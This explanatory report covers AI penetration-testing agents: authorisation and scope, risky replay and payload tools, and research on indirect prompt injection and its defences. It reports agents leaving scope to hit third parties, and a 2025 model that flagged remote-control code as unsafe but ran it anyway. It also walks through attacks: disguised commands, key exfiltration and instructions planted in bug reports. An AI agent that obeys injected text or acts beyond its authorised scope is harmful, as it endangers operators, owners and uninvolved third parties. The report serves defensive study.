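# AI Security-Testing Agents That Act on External Systems: Prompt Injection, Out-of-Scope Actions and Tool-Level Defences

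## What a security-testing agent is and what scope means

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses before an attacker does. A security-testing agent is a language model that carries out all or much of such a test by working in a loop. It chooses an action, such as fetching a web page or running a scanner, reads the result, and chooses again until it judges the task done. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for what it does, can set the task and leave the agent to work for hours.

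Security teams automated parts of this work long before language models. Earlier programs matched scanner output against databases of known flaws and drew up likely attack paths, but they depended on attack models that experts had built in advance (T Y and Nath, 2026, *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*). A language model can interpret an error message or source code that nobody wrote a rule for. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the field took two years to get from demonstrations to deployed products. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), put its autonomous testing agent on general sale on 31 March 2026.

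Estimates of how widely organisations use such agents vary considerably. CREST, an international body for security-testing firms, surveyed 62 providers in 19 countries. According to Jones (2026), in *CREST Research*, 69% of them use AI somewhere in their penetration tests, mostly to draft reports and digest data. CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing* puts autonomous, agent-based testing at only 9%. Intruder, a company that sells security testing, surveyed 500 security and engineering leaders in the US and UK, and 55% said they already use AI penetration testing across their environment, according to The Hacker News' *Quality Isn’t The Main Worry About AI Pentesting* (2026). That label can cover much less than an agent acting alone, and Intruder benefits if the market looks large, so the 9% is probably the better guide to autonomous agents, at least among professional testers. Pogorelec (2026),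 in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*, reports on providers of threat-led tests, which imitate a particular attacker and mostly serve the financial sector. None of the 11 regulated providers that answered the question lets AI carry out testing by itself. The SANS Institute (2026), a training organisation, found in a vendor-sponsored survey that 61% of practitioners use AI of any kind in simulated attacks, up from 33% a year earlier.

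### Authorisation and scope

Suppose an online shop wants its website tested and authorises a security firm to run an agent for one week against its staging site, a private copy where developers try out changes before customers see them. The staging site's menus link to the live shop, where real customers are buying things, and its checkout page sends buyers to an outside payment provider. The security firm is the operator, and the shop owns the target. The payment provider is a third party because the agent may affect its systems, even though the provider neither runs the agent nor owns what the agent has permission to test.

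*Penetration testing*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, includes a definition under which testers often issue "real attacks on real systems and data" with the same tools that attackers use. Traffic from a test can therefore look exactly like traffic from a break-in, and the difference is who has consented. In Britain, the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to get at programs or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows that it is. Under section 17, access is unauthorised when the person neither has the right to control it nor has consent from someone who does. The section applies a similar rule to other acts in relation to a computer, and it covers a person who causes such an act as well as one who performs it, which would seem to include an operator whose agent sends the request.

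Suppose the agent sends the staging site a request designed to expose a flaw in its login page. The shop has paid for that test. If the agent sends the same request to the payment provider, it is attempting an intrusion. Testing the live site falls between these two cases, because the shop could have authorised it but chose not to. An honest mistake about which machine is being tested may spare the operator a conviction for unauthorised access, since the offence requires knowledge, but it does not help the machine's owner.

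Scope is the set of systems, actions and times that the authorisation covers. In *Pre-engagement Interactions*, a chapter of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), written by experienced testers, scope begins with a list of network addresses or domain names and a start and end date. The client also has to decide whether testers who get in should look around, try for the highest privileges, or leave stored passwords alone. Tests that might crash a service need a separate discussion, and preferably a separate copy of the system. Before testing begins, the testers should check that the client owns the listed machines, because a wrong address may belong to a hospital or a government agency.

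According to the same chapter, clients "do not speak for their third party providers", so a tester needs the provider's own permission. The shop in the example therefore cannot put its payment provider in scope. This permission matters even more with cloud hosting, because one physical disk may hold the data of several unrelated organisations.

All of this advice assumes a human tester, who can phone the client when a link leads somewhere unexpected. For an agent, somebody has to turn the contract into settings. AWS's *Enable penetration test* describes the setup for a commercial agent, which includes verifying that the customer owns the domain. The customer then names the targets, excludes any paths on them that are off limits, and lists outside services that the agent may reach but not test (AWS's example is the payment company Stripe). The agent needs to reach these services because a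 site that depends on them does not work properly without them. An agent testing the shop's checkout, for example, may well have to load the payment provider's page. Whether it has stayed in scope then depends on what it does there, which can't be determined from a list of addresses.

### One turn of the loop

*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 popular open-source testing agents. Their designs vary widely, but nearly all of the machinery falls into two parts, an orchestrator and a worker. The orchestrator is the software that runs the model's loop, holds its memory and keys, and issues tool calls. The worker is the environment that carries out those calls, usually a container (an isolated compartment on the operator's computer).

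A turn begins when the orchestrator assembles the model's context, the text the model works from. It contains the operator's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model then outputs a proposed tool call. Noumi and colleagues write such a call as a triple, *a* = (τ, θ, *u*), where τ is the tool, θ its arguments and *u* the intended target. For the staging site, these might be a page-fetching tool, the path of the login page and the site's address. At this stage the call is only text and has had no effect on the outside world.

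The orchestrator reads that text and issues the call, perhaps after a check. Noumi and colleagues propose a design in which a conventional program, called a mediator, decides whether each call runs. Many working tools have looser checks, and five of the 12 agents that Pasquini and colleagues examined have no guardrail.

Next the worker turns the call into a command and runs it, typically on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools installed. The worker is usually the only component in direct contact with the target. Three of the 12 agents have no container, so their commands run directly on the operator's machine. The orchestrator adds the result, such as a page, an error message or a scanner's listing, to the context, and the model proposes its next call. The run ends when the model marks the task as done or when the run reaches a limit. In August 2026, AWS (2026) added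 a limit on the hours a test may take. By then its agent was part of a product called AWS Continuum.

Some tools in this loop only read. Others can change state or run code, and a testing agent can hardly do without these write and execute tools, because the most convincing way to prove a flaw is to exploit it. AWS's account of the agent's design describes a validation stage in which further agents try to exploit each suspected weakness, because language models produce findings that sound plausible but turn out to be wrong. Validation therefore involves more attacks, each of which must target the right machine.

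How far the target steers all this is something one can put a number on. Noumi and colleagues define the autonomy of a testing system as

α = *I*(*P*; *O*) / *H*(*P*),

where *P* is the sequence of calls that the system makes and *O* the sequence of observations it receives. The entropy *H*(*P*) measures how much the plan varies from run to run, and the mutual information *I*(*P*; *O*) measures how much of that variation the observations account for. A script that always runs the same three scanners has a constant plan, and its α is set at 0. A system whose every step follows from what it has seen scores 1. Noumi and colleagues offer α as a test of whether a product is really an agent, but it also says something about exposure, since most of the observations come from the target. A high α does not mean that a hostile target can make the agent do anything it likes. It does mean that what the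 target sends back largely decides what the agent does next, and this is the very quality that makes an agent better than a script.

### Orders and evidence in the same channel

A careful programmer can keep code and data apart. For example, a database query can have a fixed structure with a slot for the customer's name, and the database will treat anything the customer types there as a name. Language models have no equivalent slot. They receive the operator's instructions and the text of the staging site's login page as one long sequence of tokens, which are short fragments of text. Markers in the sequence show which part came from the operator and which from a tool, and developers train models to give the operator's part more weight. But this is a learned tendency, and it can fail in a way that a fixed slot does not.

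Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The injection is direct when someone types it into the prompt and indirect when it arrives through a web page, a file or a tool result. In a penetration test the operator normally controls the prompt, so indirect injection is the main concern. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) covers a study that found that hostile web content can plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory, from which they carry over to later sessions and other sites.

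Other agents that read web pages face the same problem, but it is harder for a testing agent. A shopping assistant can ignore most instructions on a page, whereas a good tester follows up leads such as a redirect, a comment left in the code or a hint about where the administrator logs in. T Y and Nath argue that existing safeguards were designed for chatbots and assume a trusted source of input, a human supervisor and output that is only text. A testing agent takes its input from systems that an adversary may control and turns its output into commands.

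### Three routes out of scope

The agent testing the staging site can end up attacking the payment provider in three ways.

The target may contain injected instructions. Somebody plants text on the staging site that directs any model reading it to the provider's servers, and the agent follows it. Although the site's owner asked for the test, an intruder may already have got in, or the staging copy may include product reviews written by strangers. Pasquini and colleagues assume an attacker with full control of the target, mainly to study the worst case, though they mention cyber conflict as a case where the assumption would be literally true.

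A target can also mislead the agent with deceptive evidence, which is false but plausible material, such as a document that makes an outside server look like part of the shop's test environment. The agent concludes that the server belongs to the test environment and continues its job. Because the material contains no commands, a filter that searches for smuggled commands would not catch it. Pasquini and colleagues report that this kind of deception worked almost every time against agents running on leading models of mid-2026, although they aimed to get into the operator's own systems, not to make the agent attack someone else.

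An agent can also go out of scope by mistake, without any attacker involved. Markovic describes a review of 111 studies in which agents often lost track of assets, credentials, sessions and authorisation as an attack moved from one stage to the next. They filed information under the wrong machine and took plausible output as proof that an action had worked. An agent makes this kind of error when it finds a password on the staging site and tries it on the live shop. The reviewers therefore want a record, for every credential, of who owns it and where the agent may use it. The review gives no rate for such out-of-scope actions. Its headline figure, that only 31% of complete test runs succeeded in one benchmark, measures how often tests fail, and most failed tests presumably harm nobody.

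Part of the cause is that a model's context has a fixed size, and when it fills up, the oldest material usually drops out. Noumi and colleagues give the example of a 200,000-token context in which standing instructions take up 12,000 tokens and each phase of a test adds about 28,000. The remaining 188,000 tokens hold fewer than seven phases. A scope statement in the standing instructions would survive, but a note from the first phase that a certain server belongs to the payment provider would not, and the model has no way of noticing that the note is missing. If the agent passes on a 1,500-token summary of each phase instead of the raw output, the context lasts about 19 times as long, but the note survives only if the summary includes it.

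Pasquini and colleagues argue that the cause matters less than it seems, because a system that limits the damage from deliberate manipulation will also limit the damage from the agent's own mistakes. This is true of controls that act on the agent's behaviour. For example, a network rule that blocks traffic to the payment provider works regardless of why the agent sent it. The argument fails for controls that look for an attack in the incoming text, because the third case involves no attack and the second contains nothing that looks like an instruction.

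### Who can come to harm

The operator is the least obvious victim, but the evidence for the risk to operators is the most thorough. The orchestrator holds the keys to paid model accounts and often to much else, and the worker runs commands that the target has influenced. Pasquini and colleagues found a way from the target to the operator's machine in 10 of the 12 agents they studied.

The target's owner has agreed to an attack only within limits. A test can lock users out of their accounts, interrupt a service or leave files and permissions altered, and the review that Markovic describes calls for testing systems to undo every change they make. In the example, the shop could lose the most if the agent moves from the staging site to the live one, which has real customer accounts and orders.

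Third parties have not agreed to the test. The payment provider does not know about it, has no contact at the security firm, and will reasonably treat the traffic as an attack. Companies that had no part in the testing had reason to do the same in 2026, when test agents got into their systems. Harm to the operator can also spread to others, because an attacker who takes over the worker can direct the agent at targets they choose, and the requests will come from the security firm's address.

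## How replay and payload tools affect outside systems

Much of a security-testing agent's contact with outside systems goes through replay tools and payload tools. A replay tool resends a recorded request, usually with parts of it altered, to see whether the target responds differently. A payload tool sends test input meant to trigger a flaw. Human testers have long used both in programs such as Burp Suite, PortSwigger's web-testing toolkit. The *Burp Suite documentation* warns that the toolkit can damage target systems and advises users to back up a target before testing it. Agents have access to the same functions, often with nobody reading each request before they send it.

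### The parts of a replay call

Suppose the agent testing the shop's staging site has recorded the request a browser sends when a customer presses "Pay". To test whether the site accepts a price set by the browser, the agent replays the request with a lower price. The call to the replay tool contains an address, a method, headers, a stored session, a body and a number of repeats.

The address contains a server name and a path on that server, often with parameters such as an order number. If the agent changes the server name, the request goes to another machine, which may belong to somebody else. A redirect can also send the agent to another machine, so address checks have to cover redirected requests as well as the first one. If the agent changes the order number, it may reach another customer's order. The method is a word such as GET or POST that specifies the kind of operation requested.

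Some request headers protect data. *RFC 9110*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's 2022 standard defining what web requests mean, describes how a header can make an update conditional on the current state of a record. Clients use this to avoid overwriting a change that someone else has just made. An agent that drops the header while simplifying a recorded request loses that protection.

The stored session is a cookie or token from an earlier login, and it determines whose permissions the request uses. A replayed request that fails for an ordinary shopper may delete a product when sent with an administrator's session. AWS encourages customers to create new credentials for each test, with suitably limited permissions. The request body holds the submitted data, here a price, a quantity, a delivery address and an email address. If the shop copied live data into its staging database, that email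 address belongs to a real customer, who may get a confirmation for an order they never placed.

These effects multiply with the number of repeats. A limit on each call does not limit the total, because, as Noumi and colleagues point out about tool budgets, *n* calls that each respect a cap can still add up to *n* times the cap. If each call allows 20 repeats, 50 calls can make 1,000 requests.

Even when every part of a call is permitted, its effects can reach systems outside the scope. When the staging server receives an order, it may send requests to a payment provider to charge a card and to a mail service to email a receipt. The agent has contacted neither company, so a network rule on the agent's side would detect only permitted traffic to the staging site. AWS acknowledges that "unintentional or non-obvious business logic interactions" can occur despite its guardrails, so it always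 recommends testing a pre-production copy. This protects the payment provider only if the copy uses the provider's test mode.

### Safe and idempotent requests

RFC 9110 defines an HTTP method as safe if it is essentially read-only, meaning the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE are safe, while POST, PUT and DELETE are not. The distinction is partly meant to let automated programs such as search-engine crawlers follow links without causing harm, so it seems an obvious basis for controlling an agent.

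However, the standard defines a safe method by what the client asks for, and the server may do something else. The standard's example is content-editing software that puts the action in the address, as in "page?do=delete". The site's owner must disable such actions for safe methods. If the owner hasn't, a program that fetches every link will delete pages. Penetration tests look for mistakes like this, so a rule that allows only GET requests gives the least protection to the sites that most need testing. A GET request can also carry a payload in its address.

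A request's body is no better guide to whether the request is safe. IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft standard, describes a safe method that carries its query in the body. http.dev's *HTTP Methods* now lists it as a numbered standard, RFC 10008. The same reference notes that Google's crawlers occasionally send PUT and DELETE requests because scripts on the pages they load initiate them. An agent that opens a page in a browser just to read it could presumably send such requests too, without the model choosing to.

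An HTTP method is idempotent if sending the same request several times is intended to have the same effect as sending it once. PUT, which replaces a record with the version supplied, is idempotent, and so are DELETE and all the safe methods. POST, which hands data to the server to process in its own way, generally is not. Flavio Copes' *Safe and idempotent methods* gives the standard example of a repeated purchase request that might create two orders.

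This matters most when the agent replays the "Pay" request and the connection drops before an answer arrives. The server may have placed the order even though the reply was lost. RFC 9110 advises clients not to retry such a request automatically unless they know that a repeat is harmless or that the original never took effect. A language model goes against this advice if it treats "connection closed" as "failed" and calls the tool again. Retries can also multiply across layers. If the network library, the orchestrator and the model each try up to three times, one intended order can become 27 requests.

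When AWS's agent has no fixed automatic check for a type of flaw, it replays the steps of the finding during validation to gain confidence that the flaw is real. If those steps include placing an order, the replay places another order.

Idempotence gives little protection against unwanted deletions, because it covers only identical requests and replay tools are usually used to vary them. Sending the same DELETE request 50 times removes one order, but changing the order number each time can remove 50. A server may also reply that it has accepted a deletion but not yet carried it out. An agent that checks immediately will find the record still there, and may conclude that its test failed and move on to the next record.

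### What a payload changes

AWS instructs its agent to choose payloads that only detect a flaw where it can. For example, if the agent can insert its own instructions into a database query, it should read the database's version number rather than delete a table. Either would prove the flaw, but reading the version number leaves the data unchanged.

Detection can still affect systems beyond the target. The target's reply does not always show whether a payload worked, so some payloads make the target contact an outside server, which the tester checks for the request. Burp Suite includes a service for this called Collaborator. AWS's agent also tests for server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an attacker make a server read or update internal resources. When such a test succeeds, the target sends the request using its own access. The shop's staging server may be able to reach systems that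 the agent cannot, including some that the shop forgot to mention when it agreed the scope.

Other payloads prove a flaw by changing data. The agent might lower the price of an order or reset a test customer's password, then check that the change took effect. This is stronger evidence, and some flaws are hard to demonstrate otherwise. The tester can often restore the old price afterwards, but cannot recall a receipt already sent, and reversing a card payment requires the payment provider to act.

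Some payloads leave something behind, such as an uploaded file, a new account or a script stored in a product review. AWS's agent looks for flaws such as arbitrary file upload and cross-site scripting, in which a site passes an attacker's script to its visitors. A stored test script can run in the browser of anyone who later opens the page, and an uploaded file or leftover account can give a real intruder a way in. The agent may also lose track of what it left, because its record of early steps can drop out of its context before clean-up begins.

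These categories describe results, but the agent has to choose a payload before it knows the result. Input meant only to detect a flaw may end up in a log that another program processes a week later. A normally harmless request can also crash a fragile server. The effect of a payload therefore depends a good deal on the condition of the target, not just on the agent's intention.

### From scanner controls to a raw shell

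The range of possible effects depends heavily on how general the tool is. ZAP (2026), an open-source web scanner, gives agents fixed-purpose tools to start a scan, stop it, check its progress and generate a report. Agents can also read ZAP's data through a separate read-only channel. The agent supplies a target and perhaps a scan policy, and the scanner's own code composes the requests. This rules out many effects, such as sending an email or copying files off the operator's machine, but a single call to start an active scan still launches a long series of attacks on whatever address the agent supplied.

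A general HTTP tool lets the model write the request itself. An agent can use it to read a page, cancel an order or change the settings of a cloud account, as long as the service accepts web requests and the session has permission. A raw shell runs any command the model types, so it can do everything the HTTP tool can, as well as use other network protocols, read keys stored on the worker, and install or write new programs. Reviewers can learn little in advance about what a shell tool will do, because the model has not yet written the commands. Restricting tools can considerably reduce what an agent is able to do, but some tests need the broader access.

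Products increasingly offer the full range of these tools together. In July 2026, PortSwigger released documentation for its agent, Burp AT. PortSwigger's *Tools* (2026) lists groups of tools that search recorded traffic, replay requests, send many variations of a request and run scripts. Users can turn off individual tools. One group can add systems to Burp's scope or remove them. Calling a tool in this group does not contact any outside computer, but it may determine which computers are permitted targets for later calls.

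### Labels in the Model Context Protocol

Language models access many of these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to outside software. The AI application connects as a client to a program called an MCP server, which offers the tools. The server provides each tool's name, description and accepted arguments, and can add labels describing the tool's behaviour.

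The specification's 2025 versions define four such labels. A read-only tool does not modify its environment. A destructive tool may delete or overwrite things rather than only add them. An idempotent tool has no further effect when the client calls it again with the same arguments. An open-world tool, such as web search, deals with outside entities rather than a closed set such as the agent's own notes. If the server omits the labels, the client should assume by default that the tool changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world.

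Under the specification, these labels are hints, and clients should not rely on them when they come from an untrusted server. The protocol does not check a label against what the tool's code does, so a tool that a server marks read-only can still delete a file when a client calls it. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for managing MCP servers, lets administrators edit the read-only and destructive labels. To block calls to a tool, administrators have to turn it off with a separate control.

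Even accurate labels have limits. They apply to a tool rather than to each call, so an HTTP tool has the same label whether it fetches the shop's home page or deletes a customer. A tool that can only place orders adds records without overwriting any, so its maker could truthfully label it non-destructive even though each call charges somebody's card. A client can use the labels to decide when to ask for a person's approval, but it has to make that request itself.

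PortSwigger's *MCP Server* (2025) describes the company's MCP server as an extension that connects Burp Suite to AI clients. The user sets it up in a Burp tab and connects the client to it, either directly or through a small relay program included with the extension. A copy of the project's instructions on Claude Marketplaces describes a separate switch for tools that can edit Burp's configuration. Such a switch lets the user decide whether those tools are available at all, however they are labelled.

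PortSwigger also notes that data sent to external tools through the extension falls under those tools' own data policies. A read-only search of Burp's recorded traffic changes nothing on the shop's site, but the results may contain customers' details and session cookies. If the model runs on another company's computers, that company receives this data.

Attackers can also call these tools without going through the agent. Vulners' *DNS Rebinding SSRF in Burp Suite MCP Server Enables Internal Network Access* describes a flaw that let a malicious website connect to the MCP server on a tester's machine and use its request-sending tool to make arbitrary requests to internal networks and other local services. An accurate label on the tool would not have prevented this, because the attacker had no reason to consult it.

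### Two commercial agents under test

Security researchers have also shown tools in commercial products running in ways their developers did not intend. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two such cases in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, from tests their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025 on unnamed proprietary agents. Neither product was a security-testing agent, but both gave a language model tools that could run code, and both took input from people the operator had little reason to trust.

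One product was an assistant that diagnosed and fixed bugs on GitHub. When a developer tagged a bug report, the assistant read it, examined a copy of the code and proposed a repair. It had tools for browsing files and a terminal tool that accepted only commands on an approved list. The testers acted as an outsider who could file bug reports but not change the code. They planted instructions in a report that got the assistant to alter its working copy of the code, which influenced the repair it proposed. The assistant often relied on the report when it contradicted the code.

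The terminal tool led to a more serious result because some approved commands had little-known features that could start other programs. The testers used these features to run their own code on the computers hosting the assistant, and from there reached internal storage that held copies of other customers' code. The user could not see the planted instructions, although the developers had argued that a user who tags a report consents to every action the assistant then takes. The existing monitoring did not flag the activity because it came from a trusted internal service.

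The second product let users build their own chatbots with a Python interpreter and custom tools. When the testers asked for code that would open a connection giving them remote control, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging page also ran the custom tools without involving the model, so a refusal by the model would not have stopped them from running. The product did not restrict outbound traffic, so code running there could contact any address on the internet.

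The tests covered only two products, and the testers were trying to cause these calls, so the results don't measure how often an agent misuses a tool by accident. They do show that a list of approved commands and the model's own caution both failed in products that had gone through formal review. The models date from 2025, and current ones may well refuse more often, but the features of the approved commands and the open network did not depend on the model.

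### How small risks add up

An agent makes so many calls that even a rare accident can become likely over a whole test. Let *p* be the chance that one call has an unintended effect on an outside system, and let *n* be the number of calls. If *p* is the same for every call and the calls are independent, the chance that all of them pass without such an effect is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one is therefore

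1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The published configuration of Inspectra, a testing platform built by Noumi and colleagues, gives some idea of *n*. It allows six reconnaissance agents up to 60 turns each and five exploitation agents up to 15 each, for a maximum of 435 turns, or 435 calls at one call per turn. The values of *p* in the table are illustrative, not measured.

| Chance per call | 10 calls | 100 calls | 435 calls | 1,000 calls |
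|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 35.3% | 63.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63.4% | 98.7% | over 99.9% |

To keep the risk for a 435-call test below 5%, the security firm testing the shop would need a *p* of about 1 in 8,500. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent is that reliable would take roughly 25,000 calls without an accident, or nearly 60 full tests, so a handful of clean trial runs is very weak evidence.

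An agent that completes one clean run may act differently on the next. Noumi and colleagues put the chance that two runs make the same choices throughout at no more than κᴸ, where *L* is the number of decisions and κ is the highest chance that any one of them comes out the same way twice. If κ is 99% and there are 435 decisions, the two runs match at most 1.3% of the time. A second test of an unchanged staging site will therefore almost certainly include calls that the first did not.

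The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that calls go wrong independently. An agent that wrongly concludes that the payment provider's server belongs to the shop will probably send it many requests as a result. For the same average *p*, this clustering makes a completely clean test more likely than the table suggests, but it also means that a bad test contains many harmful calls. In the extreme case, with *p* at 1 in 1,000, 999 tests in 1,000 would have no harmful calls, and all 435 calls in the remaining test would be harmful. The expected number of harmful calls per test is 0.435 with or without clustering.

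*p* also varies between calls. Suppose 400 of the 435 calls only read pages, with *p* at 1 in 100,000, and the other 35 change data, with *p* at 1 in 100. The total risk is about 30%, but the reading calls alone would contribute only 0.4%. Making fewer write and execute calls would therefore reduce the risk far more than shortening the test overall.

This analysis covers only accidental harm. A *p* estimated from ordinary tests does not apply if someone who controls the target studies how the agent responds and puts the same trap on every page it visits.

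## Instructions hidden in what the target sends back

The simplest trap hidden in a target's responses is an instruction addressed to the agent, known as indirect prompt injection. In 2025 it worked on one popular testing agent about nine times in ten. Current models resist it far better, but the size of the improvement depends on the attacker's skill, the number of attempts and the software around the model.

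### From a response to a tool call

Suppose a product review on the staging site contains an instruction to send a request to the payment provider. The agent fetches the page during an ordinary survey of the site, and the orchestrator adds the response to the model's context. The response includes parts a visitor wouldn't see, such as comments in the page's code.

The model processes the review together with everything else in its context. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, trace the weakness to attention, the operation through which a language model combines information from different parts of a text:

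Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*.

Each token has a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of *Q*, *K* and *V*. The product *QK*ᵀ scores how well each query matches each key, and dividing by the square root of *d*ₖ, the length of a key, keeps the scores in a manageable range. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The model uses these weights to average the values, and the formula has no term for who wrote a token.

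Training reduces the influence of tool output and can make it very small, but cannot rule it out, because softmax gives every token it includes a weight above zero. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning conclude that a model cannot maintain a security boundary inside its context, which goes a little too far given how much training can reduce that influence.

If the model follows the instruction in the review, it outputs a tool call aimed at the payment provider. The orchestrator receives a correctly formatted call that doesn't show which passage prompted it, and the worker runs it. Even if the model ignores the instruction at first, the review stays in the context and can affect later steps.

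### Why an instruction can pass for a finding

A testing agent has to follow up on leads such as passwords, commands and openings that the owner left exposed by mistake. An attacker can disguise an instruction as one of these leads.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning demonstrated this on CAI, an open-source framework for security agents. In their main example, the agent checked a web server and found nothing unusual, then fetched a page that presented a disguised command as a security flaw. The agent reported a vulnerability, worked out what the command did and prepared to run it. The researchers stopped the run there because the command would have given the attacker control of the machine the agent was running on. The disguise got the command past simple filters and made the text look like something a tester ought to investigate. The agent also had instructions to exploit flaws automatically where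 possible, so running the command seemed to be part of its task.

In another variant, the agent sent the settings stored in its environment, including an access key, to the attacker's server. CAI has thousands of users, and Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning point out that a single hostile server could collect keys from every tester who scanned it.

These attacks were aimed at the operator, but the same confusion could lead an agent to attack a third party. Many injected instructions stand out because they are unrelated to the user's task, such as text in an email telling a calendar assistant to transfer money. In a penetration test, an instruction to attack the payment provider looks much like the agent's assigned work except for the wrong address.

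### Fourteen attacks and a four-layer defence

Rynning found the flaw in CAI and reported it to the developers, who include Mayoral-Vilches. The two then tried 14 variants of the attack ten times each against an unprotected agent. Of the 140 attempts, 128 succeeded (91.4%), in about 20 seconds on average. The paper also gives a success rate of 100%, which counts a variant as successful if it worked at least once. The most direct attacks succeeded on all 20 attempts, while one that hid its instruction in comments succeeded on 7 of 10.

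CAI already put markers around tool output, with an instruction to treat it as data. The markers did not stop the attacks, and Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think they made matters worse by leading the model to treat the content as trustworthy. They report no comparison with and without markers, so their evidence shows only that the markers failed. Markers may fail because they are text in the same sequence as the content they enclose, and an attacker can imitate them. Microsoft combines spotlighting, a technique for setting untrusted input apart, with hardened instructions and a filter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

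The repaired version of CAI has four layers of defence:

- The agent can run its commands in a container, which limits the damage if an attack succeeds.
- The tool that fetches pages searches them for signs of injection. It returns an error instead of a suspicious page and labels everything else as external data.
- A check on file writing stops the agent from saving scripts that contain certain disguised commands.
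- Further checks examine the model's input and its proposed commands, using both fixed patterns and an AI model.

With these layers in place, none of the 140 attempts succeeded. The paper's summary gives the added delay as under 12 milliseconds, but its results section gives an average of 12.3 milliseconds. Either delay is negligible for an agent that takes seconds over each step. A call to a large language model usually takes much longer, so the AI check presumably ran on few requests or was not included in the measurement. The paper reports a false alarm rate below 0.1% but does not describe how it was tested.

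### What a perfect score is worth

The page filter searched for wording that Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning had used in their own attacks. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that they fixed the flaws they had found, but little evidence that the defence would stop an attack somebody else worded differently.

The 140 attempts were 14 attacks repeated ten times, so for a question about new attacks the sample size is closer to 14. At 95% confidence, zero successes in 14 independent samples of possible attacks is compatible with a true success rate as high as 19%, whereas zero in 140 would put the rate below about 2%. Even the 19% figure is generous to the filter, because a real attacker would look for an attack that it misses instead of picking one at random.

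The false-alarm rate matters more for a testing agent than for most others. Each false alarm replaces a page with an error, and the page goes untested. To show with 95% confidence that the filter flags fewer than one harmless page in 1,000, a test would need about 3,000 harmless pages with no false alarms. Those pages would have to resemble the ones testers read, which often contain commands, scripts and examples of attacks.

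The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured how much more often attacks succeed when they are designed for a specific model. It tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an October 2024 model that was then among the most resistant to hijacking. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using a random selection of simulated office tasks, and the success rate rose to 81% on other tasks they had held back. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, messaging and banking environments, which they were not designed for.

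The model was the same in both tests, so the 11% mostly reflected how well it coped with attacks that were already known. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, but measuring a defence against old attacks is still a problem. Other researchers have since found adaptive attacks that easily got past defences whose reported attack success rate was zero. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning call their own defence fragile, because any new ability in the model may open a way around it and a defender has to block every way in.

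### Injection as a defence

Some researchers have used the same weakness to protect systems from attacking agents. Mantis, a 2024 system by Pasquini and colleagues, sets up decoys on a machine, such as a badly configured file server. According to their paper, an agent that falls for a decoy receives responses containing injected instructions, which the defender can use to steer the agent.

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presents a broader set of 15 techniques and a tool, CHeaT, that plants them in logs, file names and configuration files. They aim to stop an agent, slow it down long enough for people to respond, or reveal its presence. One uses passwords containing characters that people and language models copy differently, so a stolen password shows which of them read it. Others exploit agents' tendency to follow one lead until it is exhausted, or trigger a model's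 safety training so that it refuses to continue. Most rely on deceptive evidence instead of prompt injection, although adding injection made the defences more successful.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested the defences on 11 practice machines, and the defences protected all of them against the testing tools of the time. The researchers assumed that no person would step in when the agent got stuck, which is reasonable for a fast automated attack but less so for a supervised test. The models they observed included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so the result is weak evidence about current agents.

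Defences like these also complicate authorised testing. Decoys affect a criminal's agent and one hired by the owner in the same way, so an owner who forgets to mention them may disrupt their own test. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also got agents to run untrusted code on the attacker's own machine. If this happened during an authorised test, the code would run on the security firm's machine.

### A public competition

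*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a large public competition in indirect injection run by the security company Gray Swan AI. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. The main results come from 37 of these scenarios, because the organisers used the other four in a trial round.

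In each scenario, the attacker controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email, a review or a comment in a file. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and did not reveal the attack in its final answer. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, compared with 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% for Kimi K2 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. General ability explained little of the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded about 1.8 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

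These rates understate the danger to third parties because they exclude attacks that the agent carries out but then reports to its user, which harm an outside company just as much as concealed ones. When those attacks are included, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied about 16% of the time, and the more robust models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, complied between 1% and 3% of the time.

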